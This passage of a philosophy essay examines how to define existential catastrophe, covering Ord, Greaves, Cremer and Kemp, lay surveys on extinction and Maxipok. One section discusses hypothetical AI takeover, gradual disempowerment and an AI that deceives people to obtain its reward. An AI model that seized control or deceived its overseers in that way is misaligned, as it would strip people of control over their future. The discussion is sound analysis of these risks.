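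The table complicates Cremer and Kemp's proposal, which treats extinction as the case on which people with different values are most likely to agree, and dystopia as the contested one. The three views differ most on painless extinction, while each gives some reason to object to a cruel and permanent tyranny. Cremer and Kemp could answer that a real extinction would probably be violent and terrifying, which is bad on all three views.

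### A placeholder, five grounds and a long reflection

Cotton-Barratt and Ord tried to avoid the dispute by letting "value" stand for whatever we care about. *Are existential risks just about humanity* reads Ord's "potential" in the same way, as the ability to bring about or protect "whatever turns out to be of value". In Edge's *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, Ord says the potential is vast "however you think about achievement". Whether people have in mind well-being, just societies, knowledge or art, he thinks almost all of it should lie in the future.

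Ord also argues that protecting humanity doesn't depend on one moral theory. He gives five grounds:

- **The present:** a catastrophe would harm or kill the people alive when it struck.
- **The future:** it would destroy everything that later generations could have had.
- **The past:** it would betray the ancestors who handed down their work and hopes, and would erase what they made.
- **Virtue:** in risking its whole future, humanity shows a lack of patience, prudence and wisdom.
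- **Cosmic significance:** the Earth may be the only place in the universe with intelligent life, and humans the only beings who can deliberately steer the future towards what is good or just.

Ord says the case based on the future inspires him most, but someone who rejects it can still accept another. Cremer and Kemp partly agree. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. They object that such reasons support avoiding extinction but not strong longtermism.

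The five grounds also give uneven support to Ord's list of catastrophes. A permanent plateau at today's level would preserve what past generations made and do no immediate violence to anyone. Ord's examples of what people who cherish humanity's past would have reason to oppose are extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation. Only the appeal to the future, and perhaps the appeal to cosmic significance, gives a strong reason to call a comfortable plateau a catastrophe.

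*Existential risk as common cause* lists people who may have no reason to work on existential risk. They include egoists, people who care far more about those close to them than about distant strangers, and those, such as Kantians, who aim to honour a value in their own conduct rather than promote it in the world.

Ord's other reply is to postpone the choice of an ideal. In his plan, humanity first reaches "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It can then begin the "long reflection", taking as long as it needs to compare the futures still open to it. Only afterwards does it try to fulfil its potential. He thinks moral philosophers have concentrated on wrong actions and bad outcomes, so their theories of the best futures are at an early stage. The long reflection would also need scientists, economists and political theorists to work out which futures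 are feasible.

Cremer and Kemp think Ord's plan is circular. To know that it is safe, humanity must know which events would destroy its potential, but the plan leaves working out what that potential is until later. They consider the natural reply that an asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good futures, whichever of them turns out to be best. This reply works well for extinction, because nobody needs to choose among those futures to see that extinction rules out all of them.

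Keeping options open works less well when different routes to safety close off different futures. A transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a threat to humanity's potential, while someone else sees the threat in faster progress. Bostrom has argued that preventing some disasters may require ubiquitous surveillance and policing, which an authoritarian state could take over. People have to make such choices before the long reflection begins. Even a policy of keeping options open requires some value judgments, such as Ord's judgment that a world tyranny is not an option worth keeping.

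Ord's definition does not presuppose utilitarianism, because it leaves open which futures are valuable. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both use it, and both can agree that a painful extinction would destroy humanity's potential. But they will disagree about how the definition applies to a stable world without growth.

### Definitions without values

One way to avoid this is to define the catastrophe by facts that people can check whatever their values, and extinction is the obvious candidate. Greaves's best version is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Like Bostrom's 2013 wording, it allows for a natural end and for successor species. Values guided her choice of words, but an observer could apply them without making a moral judgement.

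Cremer and Kemp would rather study *Homo sapiens*, because researchers can ask living humans what they want. That makes the subject more concrete but brings back what Torres calls the problem of good extinction, since *Homo sapiens* would count as extinct even if it had evolved into something better.

Greaves objects to extinction-only definitions mainly because they leave out permanent collapse and tyranny, which worry people as much as extinction does. She also gives the example of climate change so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people from then on. She knows of no definition that covers such cases without using evaluative terms.

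Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a descriptive definition might still have advantages, because some scientific settings discourage openly evaluative language and people with different values could share a descriptive term. Neither argument persuades her. Scientists can leave the general concept evaluative and study particular events, such as a regime becoming permanent, in more neutral terms, which is close to the division of labour that Cremer and Kemp recommend. A descriptive definition lets people agree about which events are existential catastrophes while they argue about how bad those are, whereas an evaluative one lets them agree that existential catastrophes are terrible while they argue about which events qualify. Greaves finds neither debate clearly more useful than the other.

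She does see a use for adding some descriptive conditions to an evaluative definition, as she does with permanence, because they direct attention to the cases that matter most in practice. But whoever picks the conditions relies on their own beliefs about which cases those are, so someone with different beliefs may find that the narrower definition leaves out cases they consider important.

### What lay people think of extinction

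The psychologists Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested one part of this dispute in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), adapting Parfit's comparison of peace with two nuclear wars. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the difference between the second and third found extinction "uniquely bad", as Parfit did.

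In the main British study, 1,251 people each saw one of five versions. The control version described only the deaths. Another replaced humans with zebras, and a third replaced killing with sterilisation, to weaken the focus on immediate harm. The "salience" version asked people to consider the long-term consequences. In the "utopia" version, humanity recovers fully if 80% die, and unless everyone dies, it has a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way". The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans, and ran two of the versions with Oxford students and with people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

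| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Of the participants who gave the expected ranking, the percentages show how many found extinction uniquely bad. The American result for sterilisation did not differ significantly from the control. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term unless prompted to consider it. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

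Both sides can use these results. The gap between 23% of the British public and 86% of people devoted to reducing existential risk is better evidence of an unrepresentative field than the surveys Cremer and Kemp cite, although the specialist group had only 71 members. But most ordinary participants sided with Parfit when told that the future would be wonderful. That version assumed that the future is worth having, which is the point the critics dispute. The control version didn't say that the survivors would recover, so some participants may have imagined a ruined world after the smaller catastrophe. None of the versions involved stagnation or tyranny, so the experiments don't show whether lay people would accept the rest of Ord's list.

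Schubert and colleagues ran the American and Oxford replications themselves. In a later, related paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) did not repeat the comparison. They found that 66% to 69% of participants in two American samples and 70% in a Chinese sample thought extinction within the next century would be bad. Between 21% and 27% called it neither good nor bad, and fewer than 10% called it good.

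The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. These resemble Ord's appeals to the past, the future and the present. Participants considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they thought extinction would be bad even if nobody suffered.

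## Whether AI takeover counts, and what the threshold leaves out

The surveys asked people about extinction, but the AI disaster that Ord finds most plausible might leave people alive. In the chapter of *The Precipice* reproduced in the online post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, he imagines an AI system far more intelligent than humans taking control of the world. He writes that this "could easily be an existential catastrophe" because humanity "would have permanently ceded its control over the future". The outcome would depend on how a small number of people had set up the system. Ord allows that with luck it might be "good or decent", but otherwise a deeply flawed or dystopian future might last forever.

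The passage joins two claims, that humanity loses control and that the future loses its value. Ord emphasizes control. "We can choose our future," he writes in Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from the book, whereas chimpanzees and blackbirds can't choose theirs. If humanity's potential is the set of futures that people can choose, a permanent takeover destroys it almost by definition, however well the AI governs. If potential is expected value, a takeover destroys it only if the AI's future is likely to be poor. Ord's wording fits the second reading better. If losing control were enough, he would say that takeover would be a catastrophe, not that it "could easily be" one.

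The two readings differ less for someone who puts a high value on self-government. Ord mentions *With Folded Hands*, a story by Jack Williamson in which robots protect people so thoroughly that the people have almost nothing left to do. Whether that world has lost most of its value depends on how much of a life's value comes from running it oneself.

### What an AI might do with the future

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* separates the claim that humanity loses control to AI from the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith divides the danger into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones. The fifth is that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this is an existential catastrophe. He gives the sixth step 95%. The product of his six estimates is about 5% by 2070, though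 he later raised his overall estimate above 10%. Changing only the sixth step to 50% would lower the original 5% to a little under 3%. Ord says a bad future could follow "just as easily" as a decent one, which sounds closer to 50% than to 95%, but he probably didn't mean it as an estimate.

The case for a high figure is that an AI with the wrong goals would have no particular reason to produce what people value. Ord argues that human values are too complex to write down, and that nobody can yet infer them fully from behaviour. Any near-term attempt to give an AI these values would produce a flawed copy with important parts missing, and those omissions would matter more if the AI had more power.

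Greaves describes how a takeover might still turn out well. She suggests that, from an impartial view, what matters is that large numbers of beings have good lives throughout the long future. If an AI without feelings took over and humanity died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create many such beings. She offers this only as a possibility. It shows that takeover isn't an existential catastrophe by definition, but it gives little reason to lower Carlsmith's 95% estimate, because the AI would need some goal that led it to create happy lives.

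Human survival wouldn't settle whether an AI takeover counts as an existential catastrophe. In a comment on Hutchinson's (2026) essay *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance that humans survive past 2100 if AI disempowers them at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. He reasons that present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AIs with a slight preference for keeping humans alive would be enough. Another commenter finds the arguments that humans would go extinct compelling, and a third expects a takeover to kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%.

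MacAskill also expects that in nearly every world where AI disempowers humanity, it still spreads to the stars. A human-built AI is intelligent life originating on Earth, so a takeover wouldn't meet the extinction half of Bostrom's definition even if every human died. It could qualify only under the other half, the destruction of the potential for *desirable* development. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives the example of a superintelligent AI that creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, as people have conserved giant pandas. They count this as an existential catastrophe.

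If AI-controlled futures vary in quality, people may be able to influence which one they get. MacAskill notes that people can try to raise the chance that things go really well if AI takes over, and that the same work might also improve futures in which humans stay in charge.

### Whether the AI could be part of humanity

Ord uses "humanity" broadly, to include any moral agents that humans create, and this complicates the reading based on control. If the AI that took over responded to moral reasons, it would be part of humanity, and humanity would still control its future. The system Ord describes, which pursues its reward and deceives people to get it, presumably wouldn't belong. But on this reading, whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe depends on what sort of mind the AI has, as well as on who holds power.

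In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns rejects the broad use of the term. She begins with cases where the species survives but humanity seems to be over: a few people can barely keep themselves alive and can never rebuild the population, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, or every life is wretched. These cases suggest that humanity is more than a species, but if it consists only of abilities and achievements, machines could continue it with no humans left. Finneron-Burns therefore defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". On her account, replacement by machines ends humanity even if they can do everything people can, and is no better than human extinction.

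Finneron-Burns takes her reason for including the bodies from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may not matter from the point of view of the universe whether humans or robots make the discoveries, but it can matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. This gives people a reason to oppose being replaced, but it doesn't show that the machines' lives would be worth less. Someone who judges impartially can therefore accept the kinship and still not see a catastrophe. However, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition is open-ended, so anyone who shares her concern can count it as part of "value".

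| Outcome of the takeover | Can humanity still choose its future? | Is most of the value gone? | Has humanity ended, for Finneron-Burns? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People live well under an AI they can never remove | No | Only if self-government is most of what matters | No |
| The AI keeps a small, contented human population and does nothing worthwhile with the rest of the universe | No | Yes, if value grows with the size of the future | Probably not |
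| An unfeeling AI outlasts humanity and creates many happy beings | No | No, judged impartially | Yes |
| Conscious, moral machines replace humans and continue their culture | Yes, if the machines count as humanity | No, judged impartially | Yes |

### Losing control without a seizure of power

Ord also worries about "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future", in which people hand a growing share of power to AI systems and more of the future serves inhuman values. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how this might happen without any AI plotting against people. Economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI systems take over these roles, those in charge need everyone else less, and votes and wages give ordinary people less influence. Losses in one area speed up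 losses in another, since wealth buys political power and shapes culture.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different gradual route, called "accumulative" risk. Smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't reverse. The paper contrasts this with "decisive" risk, which comes from a sudden, overwhelming event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Accumulative risk ends in Ord's unrecoverable collapse, whereas the process in *Gradual Disempowerment* could leave a rich and orderly world that people no longer run.

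People might also lose control to competition. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The historical example is farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, and so tended to win when the two fought over it. Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent such a future. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on how good or bad it turned out to be, which is hard to judge early on. A forager might reasonably have called farming a disaster, yet cities, writing and modern medicine all came out of farming societies.

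A definition with a threshold handles gradual losses poorly. Suppose each of 22 steps removes a tenth of the expected value that remains. Less than 10% is left at the end, so the total loss exceeds even a 90% threshold, but no single step comes close to 50%. One of Greaves's formulations avoids the problem by comparing expected value at two times, so that a catastrophe can occur over a period without any one event causing it. This correctly counts the combined loss as a catastrophe, but it doesn't help people decide whether to take the next step, since each step on its own looks tolerable.

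### Whether halting AI would be a catastrophe

Ord thinks a permanent end to technological progress could be an existential catastrophe, which is an argument against giving up AI forever. Humanity may need advanced AI to achieve most of its potential, because people might not be able to settle other star systems, end scarcity or guard against every natural disaster without it. If so, a permanent ban would limit humanity to a tiny part of what it could have achieved, even if people lived comfortably until a supervolcano or an asteroid killed them.

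Ord accepts part of this. He writes that AI may offer protection from other existential risks and make the future brighter "than anything that could be achieved without it". He concludes that people should develop AI carefully instead of giving it up.

The claim that AI is necessary is the weak point. Even if AI would make progress much faster, humanity may have hundreds of millions of years to make the same progress without it. The ban would also have to be permanent. Later generations could repeal a treaty unless some authority had the power to stop them indefinitely, and such an authority might be a dystopia whatever it banned.

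A reversible pause doesn't meet the definition, because humanity loses only time and keeps the same futures open. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A pause can still carry an existential risk, because it might become a permanent ban. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause cuts the risk of a catastrophic takeover from 20% to 10% but has a 3% chance of never ending. The chance of avoiding both outcomes is 0.97 × 0.90, or about 87%, compared with 80% without the pause. On these figures the pause is worth it, but it wouldn't be if the chance of its never ending were above about 11%.

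MacAskill argues that even a short slowdown of the period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software may bring much of the benefit of slowing down. If the value of lengthening this period grows with the logarithm of its length, every doubling is worth the same. Extending it from six months to a year would then gain as much as extending it from one decade to two, and should be far easier. He suspects that the gains diminish even faster than that. Someone who thinks the problems would take decades to solve could reply that the first extra months achieve very little.

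### Maxipok and the futures it ignores

The threshold matters most to people who follow Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb for acting out of impartial concern for others. Under this rule, they should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe, and making an OK outcome better doesn't count. Michael Dickens's essay on "disappointing futures" discusses futures this leaves out, in which civilisation avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but still never becomes what it could have been.

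Following Maxipok could also do harm. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an imaginary case in which small terrorist groups can build weapons capable of killing everyone, and governments are considering a strong world government. Maxipok recommends the world government because it would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, even though it would also fix in place more authoritarian rule and less diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

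To show what has gone wrong, MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action x into two parts, counting the value of a catastrophe as zero:

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript b marks a baseline in which one wastes the time or money. The first term is the action's "existential impact" and the second is its "trajectory impact". If K_b is 100, the world government has an existential impact of 0.01 × 100, or 1, and a trajectory impact of 1 × (95 − 100), or −5, so expected value falls by 4. Only the first term counts under maxipok.

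The value of reducing takeover risk also depends on how good the future would be without a takeover. In a comment on the EA Forum, MacAskill imagines someone who thinks there is a 90% risk of AI takeover and that other problems, which people could influence, will halve the value of the future. The future's expected value is then 10% × 50%, or 5% of what it could be. Eliminating the takeover risk would raise this to 50%. Halving both the takeover risk and the loss from other problems would raise it to 55% × 75%, or about 41%. That is a smaller gain, but MacAskill thinks it is probably easier to achieve, and he favours a mixed strategy.

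In this example, reducing the other losses helps more after takeover risk has fallen. At the start, halving them adds only 2.5 percentage points, because takeover would probably destroy whatever was saved. Once takeover risk is down to 45%, the same improvement adds nearly 14. The result also depends heavily on the pessimistic starting figure, which is much higher than the 1% to 10% MacAskill has estimated for existential risk from AI. If takeover risk is 5%, eliminating it raises expected value only from 47.5% to 50%, while halving the other losses raises expected value to 71%.

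### Whether the future is all or nothing

Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all likely futures were either almost worthless or close to the best possible, and nobody could bring about a future in between. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy". Bostrom himself had similarly said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories".

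Bostrom expected this because he thought many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best path. MacAskill and Assadi offer the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who could learn what is good and not care, or avoid any argument that might change his mind. Less extreme societies might also fail to converge, because people could misjudge what is good or put their own interests first.

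Another defence is that a near-best future is easy to reach because there is a limit to how good things can get. A hundred billion free and happy people at peace might already be close to that limit. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse. Some bad futures would then be far worse than others, and making a terrible one less terrible could matter more than anything else.

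Dichotomy might instead be true because the best uses of matter and energy are thousands of times better than ordinary ones, so a civilisation that missed them would achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. They point out that most possible uses of resources are worthless, but that this is little evidence of which uses people are likely to choose, just as most arrangements of metal aren't cars and yet General Motors makes cars.

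Even if the best uses are that much better, different groups might divide the universe between them, with some using their shares superbly and others wasting theirs. If star systems are easy to defend, the first division could last indefinitely, and the value of the whole could fall anywhere between the extremes. A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* replies that with a vast number of groups, the good and bad shares would average out to much the same total in every future where humanity survives. Survival would then matter most again. This argument works if the groups are numerous and independent, but a handful of governments or companies could make the division.

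### The case for keeping a threshold

MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These might include the rights of digital minds, the allocation of resources in space and the design of a world government. Their proposal still uses a threshold, but it is far lower than the 50% or 90% that Greaves suggests for an existential catastrophe. The imaginary world government's 5% loss is fifty times the 0.1% threshold.

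The best defence of the higher threshold comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, Ord's co-author on the 2015 definition. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he argues that Maxipok is a heuristic, so one wrong answer doesn't refute it. He thinks it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules that people could realistically follow. He says MacAskill and Assadi make some useful suggestions but don't show that pursuing them would do more good than following Maxipok. He isn't defending Maxipok as a rule for everyone, which he says he has argued against.

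Cotton-Barratt also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy plausible. He suggests that most changes that could become permanent, predictably affect the long-term future and take humanity away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. If so, these changes would be existential catastrophes, and Maxipok would already cover them. He accepts exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that does good things with its half and one that doesn't. Neither side has much evidence about how common such exceptions are.

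Hutchinson gives another reason to concentrate on the largest losses. People's attempts to change the distant future have often failed because the effects faded within years or centuries, whereas extinction is plainly permanent. MacAskill and Assadi reply that AI could make other things permanent too, by enforcing a constitution indefinitely and restoring itself from backups if its goals drifted. A dictator might use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and then use advanced AI to stay in power for good. Hutchinson thinks it plausible that she used to focus too much on extinction, but is unsure how far to change her priorities.

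A high threshold may also be easier for rivals to agree on. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* observes that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but would struggle to agree on which values to make permanent. This is a better argument for a joint effort against extinction, and perhaps against AI takeover, than for one against everything on Ord's list. Governments that would readily sign a treaty to prevent human extinction might each see another's political system as the dystopia to avoid.
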